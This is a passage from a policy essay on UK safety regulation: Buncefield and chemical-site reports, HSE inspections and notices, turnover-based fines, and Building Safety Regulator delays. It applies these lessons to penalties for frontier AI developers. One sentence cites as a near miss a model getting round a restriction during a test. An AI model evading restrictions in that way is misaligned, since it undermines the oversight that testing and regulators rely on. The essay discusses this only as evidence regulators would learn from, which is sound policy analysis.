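Even the closest examination of that report might not have prevented the accident. An operator can describe a sound testing regime while the switch on the tank does not work, and only a visit would reveal the fault. According to HSE's *Buncefield Explosion Mechanism Phase 1 (Volumes 1 and 2)*, no hazard assessment of the depot before the accident would have anticipated such a severe explosion. An acceptance regime might not have done better, since HSE accepts offshore safety cases without first checking them against the platform.

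HSE and the Environment Agency secured convictions against five companies, which had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*. That was less than 1% of the estimated cost of the accident. SHP reports that HOSL was fined £1 million for breaching COMAH, and that the oil company Total was fined £3 million for breaching sections 2 and 3 of the 1974 Act. The larger fine was for breaching the general duty that covers every employer, and prosecutors could have brought that charge even if there had been no safety reports.

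The government kept the system of examined reports and tightened the standards behind it. The independent Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board made 78 recommendations. According to its *Buncefield MIIB final report volume 2b*, the first was that operators and the regulator should make sure they had identified every foreseeable major accident. In 2009 a group of regulators, companies and trade unions set new benchmarks for preventing overfilling, shutting down automatically and containing spills, according to HSE's *Buncefield 20 years on*. Inspectors received a guide to checking them. It had taken a disaster to produce this recognised good practice, but inspectors could now enforce it at fuel depots and had less need to argue from first principles.

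### Delay, cost and unread reports

The European Union has since adopted a similar structure for AI models, so it matters whether the chemical regime is a workable middle path. For existing sites, it clearly causes less delay than requiring acceptance would. If 350 sites each revise their reports every five years, the regulator receives about 70 reports a year on average, and refineries can keep operating if it falls behind. The regime also avoids the pressure HSE faced offshore as the 1995 deadline approached.

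New sites gain much less. They may wait a year for conclusions, twice the notice an offshore company must give before starting production (though HSE has no deadline for accepting the offshore case). Any cost savings are also uncertain, because operators pay by the hour for assessment and inspection, and a thorough examination needs the same specialists whether it ends in an acceptance or a letter.

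The obvious risk is that the regulator barely reads the reports. When a late or superficial reply stops nobody from operating, a regulator under pressure will be tempted to assess reports less thoroughly. The early returns are good evidence that HSE read the first reports critically. Its later preference for site visits also makes sense after Buncefield, where the equipment failed, but visits require enough inspectors who know what to look for.

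Even if nobody reads a report closely, inspectors can later compare its claims with the plant. The public also has a limited check on the regulator, which must publish a summary of the main accident scenarios and the date of its last routine visit for every upper-tier site.

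## Ordinary workplaces: a general duty enforced by inspectors and courts

Most British employers can open a factory or a farm without asking HSE, and sections 2 and 3 of the 1974 Act apply to them from the first day. HSE learns whether they comply by visiting them, either as part of a planned programme or because something has gone wrong. (Local councils do this work in most shops and offices.)

The UK's *Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974* lets inspectors enter workplaces at any reasonable time, take measurements, photographs and samples, demand documents and require people to answer questions. If they find a problem, they can give advice, serve a notice or start a prosecution.

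An inspector can serve an improvement notice if they believe that an employer is breaking the law, or has broken it and will probably do so again. The notice names the breach and sets a deadline for fixing it. With a prohibition notice, an inspector can order an activity to stop at once if they believe it involves a risk of serious personal injury, even if the employer hasn't broken the law. Ignoring either notice is a crime. An employer can appeal against either to an employment tribunal. An appeal suspends an improvement notice, but a prohibition notice stays in force unless the tribunal decides otherwise.

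### Enforcement before and after an accident

This model only partly relies on punishment after the event. The offence is failing to protect people from risk, so a prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone was hurt. HSE prosecuted Nofax Enterprises after serving it with nine notices, and the inspector said that HSE "will not wait until workers are seriously injured". Notices can also cover quite indirect risks. Bridges, in *HSE steps up scrutiny of workplace health risks*, describes HSE's first prohibition notice against an occupational health provider, whose untrained and unsupervised staff were checking workers for early signs of illness.

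Most of HSE's visits also take place before anyone is hurt. In the year to March 2026, it made 14,927 proactive inspections, according to HSE (2026). That was nearly three times the number of investigations that reached their target dates for completion, which included 96 into deaths and 5,387 into other incidents.

By contrast, five prosecutions that HSE publicised in November 2026 all followed accidents. HSE's *Fine for animal bedding manufacturer after worker loses fingers in machinery* (2026) describes one. The others concerned a crushed hand, a fall through a barn roof, a trainee scaffolder's death and an explosion that killed four people. This is a small sample of cases that HSE chose to announce, but the pattern makes sense because an accident brings investigators to the site, and it is hard for a company to deny a risk that has just injured someone.

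The explosion happened in December 2020 at a Wessex Water sewage works at Avonmouth, near Bristol. The charge under section 2 concerned the company's employees, including three of the dead, and the charge under section 3 concerned people it did not employ, including the fourth person killed. According to the charges, both breaches began in January 2013, nearly eight years before the explosion. The third charge was for failing to comply with an improvement notice. An inspector had issued the notice seven weeks after the deaths, ordering the company to show that it had properly assessed its fire and explosion risks, and the company missed the deadline.

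Notices can also fail because they cover only the problems the inspector saw. HSE took action over machine guards at a napkin factory in St Helens after inspections in 2010, 2014, 2019 and 2021. An operator there later lost two fingers in a different machine that had no proper guard.

Section 40 of the 1974 Act makes the defendant prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. The prosecution therefore does not have to work out the cost of every alternative from figures that the company holds. A minister defended the rule in Hansard (1975), arguing that defendants should already have considered what was practicable.

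### How much enforcement there is

HSE had the equivalent of 899 full-time inspectors in October 2025, including trainees, managers and specialists, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Health and Safety Executive* (2025). Of these, 666 were in the two grades that carry out most inspections and investigations. British Safety Council's *HSE tells MPs it has been under considerable financial pressure* reports that the chief executive, Sarah Albon, told MPs that HSE is still recovering from recruitment freezes and has too few experienced inspectors relative to new ones.

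In 2025–26 these inspectors issued over 4,800 notices, and HSE completed 265 prosecutions, according to Bridges. HSE gave a lower figure of 250 prosecutions, with a conviction rate of 88%, at its annual meeting in July 2026, according to Gordons LLP's *HSE provides enforcement insight in its Annual General Meeting* (2026). In 2024–25 HSE completed 246 prosecutions, won convictions in 96% of them, and issued about 3,200 improvement notices and 1,200 prohibition notices.

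HSE thus issues about 18 notices for every prosecution it completes, which is roughly what the Robens committee wanted. Courts seldom have to apply the test of reasonable practicability themselves. All five companies in the November cases pleaded guilty, and three admitted breaching more specific regulations on machinery or work at height instead of the general duty. In practice, many detailed regulations supplement the general duty, and inspectors use them when they fit.

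Even so, inspectors do not investigate most accidents. Employers reported 58,298 non-fatal injuries to employees in 2025–26, about 11 for every non-fatal investigation that fell due. From a survey, HSE estimated that there were 688,000 non-fatal injuries in total, including those that employers did not have to report. Another 126 workers died in accidents.

### Effects on the inspected company

It is hard to tell whether inspections make workplaces safer, because inspectors tend to visit the dangerous ones. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year whether or not anyone inspects. A simple comparison can therefore make inspections look useless or more effective than they are.

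California avoided this problem because its safety regulator chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection between 1996 and 2006. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 that were eligible but not chosen. They matched each pair by industry and region and, where several matches were available, by number of employees. They counted injuries from insurance claims instead of the companies' own logs, because inspections often lead companies to record injuries they had previously left out.

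Inspected companies had 9.4% fewer injuries, and the cost of their injury claims fell by 26%, both statistically significant results. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) added that the improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. They found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales. About 4.4% of inspected companies had closed by 2006, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

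This is the best single study of the question, but it covers only random inspections of small companies (34 employees on average) in one state. About half of American inspections follow a complaint or an accident, and those may have different effects.

Results from Canada are less encouraging. McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues found that inspections in Alberta generally did not reduce injury claims in construction, manufacturing or transport. Claims at inspected construction companies rose by 12% in the following year, relative to uninspected companies. The exception was transport companies inspected more than once, whose claims fell by 28% in the second year. If inspectors chose companies where injuries were already rising, the comparison would understate the effect of inspections. Selecting companies at random avoids this problem.

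Penalties seem to reduce workplace injuries. Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues (2016) reviewed 43 studies of safety regulation and found strong evidence that inspections leading to penalties reduce injuries, and weaker evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect. An earlier review led by Tompa found that passing new safety regulations made no clear difference to injuries, whereas penalising companies for breaking them did.

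Other reviewers are more cautious. *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, another systematic review, concluded that inspections reduce injuries in the long term but not the short term, and that the effect of fines is uncertain. It rated the evidence as low to very low quality. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* cites pooled results in which inspections cut the odds of breaking safety rules by 35% but the odds of a compensation claim by only 4%. Companies may be correcting the problems inspectors look for, many of which may have little effect on injuries.

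Inspections probably prevent some injuries at the companies inspected. A reasonable guess is that they reduce injuries by around a tenth where the hazards are ordinary and penalties are possible.

### Effects on everyone else

Inspections are so rare that the model depends on companies to comply without a visit. American regulators made 75,000 inspections in 2016, covering less than 1% of the 8 million workplaces under their rules. Levine's study could not measure whether the threat of an inspection changed behaviour at workplaces that were not inspected.

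Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, tested whether publicising one workplace's penalty deters violations at others nearby. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about workplaces with penalties above an unannounced threshold, which was $40,000 or $45,000 depending on the region. Where the threshold was $40,000, a workplace with a $41,000 penalty was probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but only the first got a press release. Johnson could therefore compare what happened afterwards at workplaces near each.

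Each press release about a penalty led to 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) compares this with other research in which an inspection led to 48% fewer violations at later inspections of the same workplace. Publicity about a neighbour's penalty thus seems to have reduced violations more than an inspection of the workplace itself. Serious accidents at the neighbouring workplaces also fell.

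Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), gave a conservative estimate of at least 40, so the exact number is uncertain, but both figures are large. The effect appeared only in places where trade unions were strong. Johnson suggests that employers feared workers would respond to the news, for example by demanding safer conditions or higher pay.

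### Three conditions and frontier developers

The general duty works in ordinary workplaces partly because there are many companies, small accidents are frequent and inspectors can recognise a breach. There are few frontier AI developers, so a regulator could afford to keep inspectors at each one all year, which would make a visit far more likely than at an American factory. But if there are only five developers, penalising one can deter at most four others, although they do watch each other closely. AI researchers may also have some of the bargaining power that Johnson found necessary, since rival companies want to hire them, but nobody has tested this.

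The small number of accidents is a more serious obstacle. Levine and colleagues could detect a 9.4% improvement because injuries were common at the 818 workplaces they studied. Suppose instead that each of five developers has a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of causing a catastrophe. There would be one about every 200 years on average. Inspections that cut the risk by 9.4% would lengthen the average gap to about 220 years, and no regulator could tell from the record of catastrophes whether the inspections had worked.

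Regulators would have to learn from near misses, such as a model getting round a restriction during a test. At Buncefield, for example, the gauge had stuck repeatedly before the explosion, and an inspector who knew that could have acted. But the studies of workplace inspection measure cuts, falls and other common injuries, and they give no reason to assume that a company with fewer minor incidents is less likely to have a disaster. HSE's separate regimes for oil platforms and chemical sites reflect the same doubt.

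Inspectors would also find it much harder to recognise a breach at an AI developer. At the animal bedding factory, the access doors had no interlock, a switch that stops the machine when someone opens them. An inspector can check for one in minutes, and machinery law requires employers to keep people away from dangerous moving parts. At an AI developer, an inspector might have to judge whether the company's tests would have revealed that a model could help someone make a weapon, or whether another month of testing was reasonably practicable. The inspector could demand the test results and question the staff, but would need to know which results were missing.

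The prohibition notice is the tool in the 1974 Act that carries over best to AI. An inspector can issue one without waiting for an accident or a conviction, and it takes effect immediately. A regulator could in principle use a similar power to halt a training run or a release. The inspector would still need enough evidence to defend the decision on appeal, and would have to act before the company published the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy, because no notice could recall them. Prosecution is far slower. Wessex Water pleaded guilty almost six years after the explosion, and a frontier developer would replace its model several times in that period.

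## Fines tied to turnover as the deterrent

Even a slow prosecution can deter a company if the fine is large enough. The Sentencing Council, which writes guidelines for judges in England and Wales, found that courts were sentencing safety offences inconsistently and that some sentences did not serve their purposes. It responded with *Health and Safety Offences, Corporate Manslaughter and Food Safety and Hygiene Offences* (2015), which ties a company's fine to its turnover. Courts have had to follow it since February 2016 unless doing so would be contrary to the interests of justice. The European Union has since linked fines for AI developers to turnover, while three US states have set fixed maximums.

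### How a court sets the fine

The law puts no upper limit on fines for breaching the general duty, but the guideline's ranges run from £50 to £10 million. A court first decides how culpable the company was. Culpability is very high if the company broke the law deliberately, and high if it fell far short of the standard, for example by ignoring workers' concerns. Culpability is medium if the company had safety systems but did not follow them well enough, and low if it made a serious effort that proved inadequate.

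The court then places the case in one of four harm categories, according to the risk the breach created. A risk of death falls in category 1 if the likelihood of harm was high, category 2 if it was medium and category 3 if it was low. Risks of lesser injuries start one or two categories down, with category 4 as the lowest. If the breach exposed several people to risk or was a significant cause of actual harm, the court must consider moving the case up a category or substantially raising the fine within its current category.

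Culpability, harm and turnover together give a starting point. These are four of the 16 combinations for each size of company:

| Annual turnover | Very high culpability, harm category 1 | High culpability, category 2 | Medium culpability, category 3 | Low culpability, category 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to £2 million | £250,000 | £54,000 | £14,000 | £200 |
| £2 million to £10 million | £450,000 | £100,000 | £24,000 | £700 |
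| £10 million to £50 million | £1.6 million | £450,000 | £100,000 | £3,000 |
| £50 million and over | £4 million | £1.1 million | £300,000 | £10,000 |

The court then raises the figure for factors such as previous convictions or cutting costs at the expense of safety, and lowers it for a good safety record, before checking it against the company's finances. A large profit margin may justify a higher fine, and the court should normally add whatever the company saved by breaking the law. In some bad cases, the court may accept that the fine will put the company out of business. It should consider the effect on employees and customers, but not on shareholders or directors.

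Suppose the company with the dangerous loading bay has a turnover of £60 million and ignored its workers' warnings. If a court judged the likelihood of a death to be medium, the starting point for the fine would be £1.1 million, which is 55 times the price of the £20,000 barrier. Even a small chance of prosecution would make the barrier worth buying.

The scale works less well for catastrophes, because its top level of seriousness is a single death. A court would probably call a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident a low likelihood, which would put the case in category 3 even if the accident would kill thousands. The number of people at risk could move the case up to category 2. With high culpability, the starting point for the fine would then be £1.1 million, the same as for the loading bay.

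### Very large companies

The starting point for a fine is fixed within each turnover band, so it falls as a share of turnover as a company grows within its band. The highest starting point, £4 million, is 8% of turnover for a company at the top band's £50 million threshold but 0.4% for one with a turnover of £1 billion. For a company with a turnover of £2 million, the highest starting point is £250,000, or 12.5%. A 2015 Sentencing Council paper records complaints that the draft guideline took a larger share of turnover from the smallest companies.

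The original guideline had only one sentence on this, under which a court might need to go outside the range where turnover "very greatly" exceeded £50 million. Courts have treated a company with a turnover of £700 million as very large, according to Gough Square Chambers' *Sentencing VLOs* (2025). In 2021, under a similar guideline for food offences, a court fined the supermarket chain Tesco £7.5 million for selling unsafe food. Tesco's turnover was about £50 billion, so the fine equalled about 80 minutes' revenue.

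The Environment Agency asked for clearer guidance, arguing that a £5 million fine affects a company with a turnover of £200 million far more than one with £4 billion. Since June 2025, courts "should consider" fines outside the range for very large companies, but the Sentencing Council set no turnover threshold and ruled out any mathematical formula. Its *Miscellaneous amendments* records an objection from the law firm Eversheds Sutherland that judges already differed considerably over which companies counted as very large. The Health and Safety Lawyers' Association also objected, calling turnover a "blunt instrument", particularly for public bodies with large budgets and no profits.

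Lawyers disagree about how much the new wording will matter. An expert at Pinsent Masons thought it could significantly raise the starting points for fines, while Litchfield, a partner at Gowling WLG, thought it mostly wrote down what courts already did. Either way, a very large company cannot estimate its likely fine, so it will find the fine harder to budget for but may also take the threat less seriously.

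### Fines before and after 2016

The Sentencing Council compared ten months of fines before the guideline was published with ten months of fines after it came into force. The average fine on an organisation for a health and safety offence rose from £40,500 to £221,700, and the median rose from £12,000 to £60,000.

The Council also compared companies of different sizes, using 161 HSE prosecutions from before the guideline and 129 from after it. Before 2016, the median fine differed little with size. It was £25,000 for companies with turnovers of £50 million or more and £20,100 for those below £10 million. After the guideline, it rose to £370,800 for the larger companies and £45,200 for the smaller ones.

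The guideline was probably the main cause, since the increase was greatest where the Council had intended it. The Council cautioned that the later offences may have been more serious. Magistrates also gained the power to impose unlimited fines in March 2015, although serious cases could already go to the Crown Court, which had always had that power.

CMS's *One year on* (2017) reported a record number of fines of £1 million or more, and higher fines even where workers suffered little or no harm. The average fine for corporate manslaughter also rose, from £268,041 to £500,640, according to DAC Beachcroft, but there have been few convictions.

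The Council's assessment covers fines but not injuries, so it cannot show whether workplaces became safer. Even the new median fine for large companies is less than 1% of turnover.

### Penalty ceilings for AI developers

The EU's AI Act uses a percentage instead of bands. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission may fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million. The Commission must first find that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It can also fine a company for giving misleading information or refusing access to a model for evaluation. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

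California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. From January 2027, New York will allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, under the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same two limits, plus a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement. In each state, only the attorney general can sue for the larger penalties. The violations include false statements, unreported incidents and a developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework.

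Two of these ceilings were once much higher. The sponsors of California's bill cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, one of several changes meant to address opposition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). New York first set maximums of $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A commentary in the New York Law Journal (2025) called the reduced penalties "modest" and reported that the governor had pressed for the cut.

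By contrast, the AI developer Anthropic (2026), in its framework for US legislation, recommended civil penalties that rise with global annual revenue and with repeated violations, for failures such as skipping a required evaluation or not reporting an incident. As one option for deterring unsafe releases, it also suggested fining developers that deploy models without adequately reducing their risks. Anthropic gave no percentage, so the size of its penalties cannot be compared with the EU's.

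For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, the ceilings are:

| Law or proposal | Highest fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | 3% |
| California | $1 million per violation | 0.002% |
| New York and Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 0.002%, then 0.006% |
| Anthropic's proposal | Rises with revenue | Not stated |

Such a company earns $1 million in about ten minutes. But revenue can also be a poor measure of how dangerous a developer is. A start-up might spend $2 billion of its investors' money on research in a year and earn only $100 million. The EU could fine it at most €15 million. Anthropic's proposal would cover that start-up, because it includes developers that spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, but a penalty based on revenue would still be small.

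### When a fine deters

A company that cares only about money will adopt a safety measure if

(p₀ − p₁) × F > C

where C is the yearly cost of the measure, F is the fine, and p₀ and p₁ are the yearly chances of having to pay it without the measure and with it. The left-hand side is the fall in the expected fine.

The figures in this example are assumed. A developer with a turnover of $50 billion could adopt a safeguard that costs $200 million a year. The safeguard would cut the yearly chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. That would prevent five deaths a year on average, a benefit of $50 million at $10 million a life. The safeguard costs four times its benefit, so a duty with a disproportion factor of 10 would require it.

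First suppose the government can fine the developer only after an accident, and the fine is 3% of turnover, or $1.5 billion. The safeguard lowers the yearly chance of a fine by 1 in 2,000, so it saves the developer an expected $0.75 million a year. No company would spend $200 million on the safeguard to save that much. The fine would have to exceed $400 billion, or eight years' turnover, to change the decision.

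Making the company pay for all the harm would not be enough either. Ten thousand deaths at $10 million each come to $100 billion, and a fine of that size gives an incentive of $50 million a year. The company would adopt safeguards that cost less than their benefits, but the duty requires more. To make a company spend up to 10 times the benefit, a fine imposed only after an accident would have to be 10 times the harm, or $1 trillion.

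Now suppose that leaving out the safeguard is itself an offence, as it would be under the 1974 Act, and that a company which adopts it pays nothing. The fine no longer depends on a rare accident. If the regulator has a yearly chance q of detecting the breach and imposing the full $1.5 billion, the developer will comply when

q × $1.5 billion > $200 million

which means when q is above about 13%. The same fine that was worth $0.75 million a year after an accident is worth $200 million at that rate of detection.

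The fixed US maximum fines would not deter this breach even if detection were certain, because $1 million is far less than the $200 million cost of the safeguard. New York's attorney general would have to prove 68 separate violations in a year before the penalties exceeded that cost.

To impose a fine, an inspector has to recognise that a safeguard is missing and the regulator has to prove that it was required, so 13% is harder to reach than it sounds, even with only a handful of developers to inspect. If each step has a 50% chance, the combined chance is 25%, and the expected fine at the EU's ceiling of 3% of turnover is $375 million, which is enough to deter the developer. But if the average fine were a third of the ceiling, the expected fine would fall to $125 million and the developer would save money by breaking the law.

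A large fine can therefore make up for imperfect detection. Fines tied to turnover strengthen inspection, but somebody still has to examine the company before an accident.

### Harms beyond a company's means

The calculation suggests raising the fine for an accident to $400 billion or more, but a company cannot pay more than it owns. A fine that large could also leave the company less able to compensate victims, an effect that courts must consider under the British guideline.

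One reply is that the company already has a strong reason to be careful, because a catastrophe might destroy it anyway through lawsuits and lost customers. This argument has some merit for a valuable company. If the accident wiped out a developer worth $500 billion, the safeguard would protect an expected $250 million of that value each year, more than its cost. For a $300 billion developer, it would protect only $150 million, and the owners would be better off without it. The argument also assumes that investigators could trace the accident to the company and that its managers believed the risk estimate.

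Fear of ruin also gives a company no reason to make an accident less severe if the smaller accident would still ruin it. A different safeguard might leave the chance of an accident at 1 in 1,000 but halve the deaths from 10,000 to 5,000. Its benefit is the same $50 million a year. But if either accident would bankrupt the developer, the safeguard saves its owners nothing. A developer that is already close to bankruptcy has even less to lose.

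Compulsory insurance could raise the sum available after an accident, and an insurer might demand safeguards before it sold a policy. But the insurer would need to be able to cover a loss of $100 billion and would have to judge the developer's safety as a regulator does. Fining a developer for a breach before anyone is hurt avoids most of the problem of covering such a large loss, since a company with a turnover of $50 billion can probably pay a fine of $1.5 billion.

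### Fines as a cost of doing business

A company that can afford a fine may decide that breaking the law is worth it. The EU's ceiling of 3% of annual turnover equals 11 days' revenue. Suppose a safety test would delay a new model by a month and cost the developer a month's revenue, about $4.2 billion. Skipping the test would be profitable even if the developer were certain to pay the maximum fine of $1.5 billion, unless the Commission could fine it repeatedly or keep the model off the market.

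Under the British guideline, a court should normally deal with this by adding the company's savings to the fine. That removes the profit only when the company is caught, so deterrence requires an extra penalty. This penalty must be at least as large as the saving if the chance of detection is 50%, and nearly seven times as large if the chance is 13%. British courts can in principle impose fines that high because the law sets no maximum, but the EU cannot fine a company more than 3% of its turnover, however much it gained.

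Higher penalties for repeat offences also help, and New York, Illinois and Anthropic's proposal all include them, but they do little to deter a first offence that causes a catastrophe. It is harder for a company to treat an order to stop as a cost of doing business, because it cannot pay to carry on. Anthropic's proposal includes such an order, which would ban a developer from releasing further models until it corrects its violations.

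### Directors

Shareholders bear the cost when a company is fined, and the managers who rejected the safeguard may have left by then. Under section 37 of Britain's 1974 Act, a director or manager is also guilty of the company's offence if they consented to it, connived at it or allowed it through neglect. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, which matters just as much to a director if the company is bankrupt.

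But whether the penalty follows an accident or the breach itself matters as much for prison sentences as for fines. In the example, if a court were certain to jail the responsible director for two years after an accident, adopting the safeguard would reduce the director's expected time in prison by less than nine hours a year. If the court could impose the same sentence for the breach itself, a 13% chance of conviction would mean an expected sentence of more than three months. Many people would fear prison more than this arithmetic implies.

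Personal liability also has drawbacks. In a large company, many people contribute to a decision about safety, and prosecutors may struggle to show who was at fault or may pick a scapegoat. Staff who fear prosecution may avoid writing down their doubts, which would deprive inspectors of the best evidence. Anthropic's proposal and the Illinois law both include whistleblower protections, which would reduce that problem but not remove it.

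The AI penalties in the EU, California, New York and Illinois apply to developers, not to their directors. Anthropic's proposal would require each developer to name the officer primarily accountable for its safety framework and to certify every year that it had followed the framework, with civil penalties for material misrepresentation. The proposal does not include a personal penalty for that officer, but naming the officer would make it easier to establish who knew about a missing safeguard.

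## High-rise buildings: an approval regime that ran short of staff

Since October 2023, nobody in England may start building a high-rise block of flats until the Building Safety Regulator has approved the design. Property developers face the same kind of barrier as offshore operators, but their applications far outnumber the 225 safety cases that HSE first accepted offshore. The regulator received 2,108 applications in its first 18 months and had not decided 1,019 of them by the end of that period, according to the trade body FIS (2025).

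### From Grenfell to gateway 2

On 14 June 2017 fire spread up the combustible cladding of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. The public inquiry found that builders could often choose who checked their work, which gave the checkers a commercial reason to be lenient. Baroness Taylor of Bolton, chair of the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee, summarised this history in a debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *The Building Safety Regulator* (2026). Dame Judith Hackitt's separate review recommended a new system for the riskiest buildings. Parliament created it in the Building Safety Act 2022, with support from all parties, and placed the new regulator inside HSE.

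The system covers blocks of flats, hospitals and care homes that are at least 18 metres tall or have at least seven storeys. A new building must pass three checks, called gateways, at the planning stage, before construction and before anybody moves in. At gateway 2, before construction, the regulator assesses whether the design complies with the building regulations and whether the project team is competent. Like a general duty, the building regulations mostly leave the designer to choose how to comply.

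The regulator has 12 weeks to decide on a new building and eight weeks to decide on work to an existing one, which can be anything from replacing cladding to refitting a bathroom. If the regulator misses a deadline, the applicant keeps waiting.

### Waits and backlogs

By March 2025 the Building Safety Regulator had decided 45% of applications on time, according to its *Building Control Approval application data* (2025). The figure was 44% for new buildings but only 2% for remediation, which mostly means replacing dangerous cladding. Many of the prompt new-build decisions were probably refusals, because new-build approvals were taking 36 weeks on average in early 2025. The regulator had approved 23% of the new-build applications that had left the system, and the other 77% were invalid, rejected or withdrawn.

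Waits then grew longer. Andy Roe, the regulator's chair, gave the autumn 2025 figure for new buildings in the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025). The other figures come from the Building Safety Regulator (2026) and its later *Building control approval application data* (2026). The 2026 figures cover only approved applications.

| Median wait in weeks | New buildings (limit 12) | Remediation (limit 8) | Internal refurbishment (limit 8) |
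|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 43 | 44 | – |
| April to June 2026 | 22 | 35 | 28 |
| 12 weeks to 1 November 2026 | 20 | 32 | 30 |

On 1 October 2025, 152 new-build applications covering 33,670 homes and 253 remediation applications covering 22,304 homes were waiting for a decision, according to the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data October 2025* (2025).

Roe told the Lords committee that gateway 2 had been a significant factor in slowing construction, particularly in London. High-rise buildings make up perhaps 20% of the government's target of 1.5 million new homes. The committee concluded that the delays had severely damaged the viability of high-rise projects, according to Inside Housing's *BSR delays ‘unacceptable’ and could see government miss 1.5 million homes target*.

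It is hard to say how many homes the approval rule itself delayed. In November 2026 developers had yet to start 24,833 homes that the regulator had already approved, slightly more than the 24,689 under construction. *UK housebuilding sector faces mounting challenges* (Loc, 2026) reported that high building costs and weak demand were also holding developers back.

The delays to remediation are more troubling because they kept people in buildings known to be dangerous. Charlie Pugsley, the regulator's chief executive, gave the committee the example of a block so unsafe that wardens watch for fire day and night. Installing a shared fire alarm there needs the regulator's approval, and the application could wait in the same queue as all the others.

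### Why the queue formed

Much of the delay came from the way the regulator assembled its review teams. Each application needs a building inspector, a fire engineer and a structural engineer, led by one of the regulator's own staff. The regulator borrowed the specialists from local councils and private firms, and it allowed six of the 12 weeks to assemble each team. According to Roe, the regulator did not choose the specialists. They also had other work, and the regulator could not tell them what to do first.

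There were also too few specialists to borrow. Roe estimated that Britain had about 650 inspectors in class 3, the grade then required for these applications, and that 200 of them were in management. Higher pay would not easily have solved the shortage. When Roe and Pugsley worked at the London Fire Brigade, they offered engineers a pay supplement, and private companies responded by paying double the salary.

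Applicants often did not know what would count as enough evidence. Roe accepted that the regulator had published too little guidance, and the committee heard that review teams gave contradictory answers on similar projects. Roe attributed some of these contradictions to honest disagreement, since two good structural engineers may reach the same result in different ways. Such disagreement is predictable when rules leave the method open. The regulator also had no senior specialist to settle these disputes, so a dissatisfied applicant had to go to a tribunal or the Secretary of State.

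Minor jobs took up the time of the same scarce staff. In June 2026, 952 of the 1,505 live applications were for work inside existing buildings. The Lords committee wanted the government to remove the less safety-critical work from the process or simplify the applications. The government has since consulted on a lighter procedure for work inside flats and for small jobs such as replacing fire doors.

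The regulator's October 2025 data give a rough idea of how much each cause mattered. They show what was holding up the 91 new-build applications still with borrowed teams. Nothing was blocking 25 of them. Of the 74 obstacles recorded for the other 66, 52 involved inspectors, engineers or experts in modelling smoke, nine involved consulting the fire service, and only 11 involved the applicant. This points to a shortage of specialists as the main cause, at least for old cases. But the regulator had already rejected many of the worst applications, so these figures understate how much time poor applications had wasted.

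### Applications that could not show compliance

The regulator's best defence is the poor quality of those applications. Tim Galloway, one of its officials, told Building Design that it was rejecting about 40% of applications because they failed to meet the requirements and another 35% because key information was missing. One applicant had written only "it complies" on the form. Baroness Taylor told the Lords that some developers could not show how they had designed a building to avoid collapse. Others submitted computer models in which the ventilation pumped smoke into the fire exits instead of extracting it. The regulator argued that the building regulations had not changed, only the way it assessed compliance.

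The regime is meant to send back designs that would let smoke fill the escape route in a fire, and the resulting delay is a benefit. Missing paperwork is weaker evidence of danger, as HSE found with the first chemical safety reports. In a sample covering 42% of failed applications, the regulator concluded that 45% of the new-build failures did not comply with the building regulations, according to Inside Housing's *Around 70% of BSR applications rejected for lack of legally required detail*. On that estimate, more than half of the failed new-build applications may have been incomplete rather than shown to be unsafe.

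Some direct evidence of what the older system let through comes from 34 recent buildings that developers started under its rules and the regulator later inherited. Roe told the committee that half were unsafe, but the regulator's own data suggest a lower figure. The regulator asked ministers to let 27 of them finish under the old rules and kept the other seven because life-threatening defects prevented anyone from moving in. Even seven out of 34 is alarming for new buildings. These buildings may not be typical, though, since projects usually pass to the regulator because the body checking them has stopped trading.

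Nobody can yet say whether the new regime produces safer buildings. By November 2026 no new building that had passed gateway 2 had reached the final check before occupation.

### In-house teams and outside contractors

In August 2025 the regulator set up a central team, the Innovation Unit, to handle new-build applications with inspectors and engineers under its own control. By October it had the equivalent of nine full-time inspectors and was aiming for 27. The unit made its first six final decisions in a median of 22 working days, but those applications had evidently ended early, since its applications were taking a median of 30 days just to reach a third review meeting. Between November 2025 and January 2026 the unit issued 39 decisions, finding the application invalid in 56% of them and approving it in only 13%, according to NFRC's *Navigating Gateway Two* (2026). As more applications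 went through full assessment, the median approval time settled at around 22 weeks.

For remediation and refurbishment, the regulator began sending applications to large engineering firms in bundles of 20 to 40, a method it calls batching. By May 2026 a batched application took 12 to 14 weeks from reaching the firm to a decision, according to the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026). That excludes any earlier wait. Batching relies on firms that work for the construction industry, so the regulator has to watch for the conflicts of interest that the Grenfell inquiry criticised.

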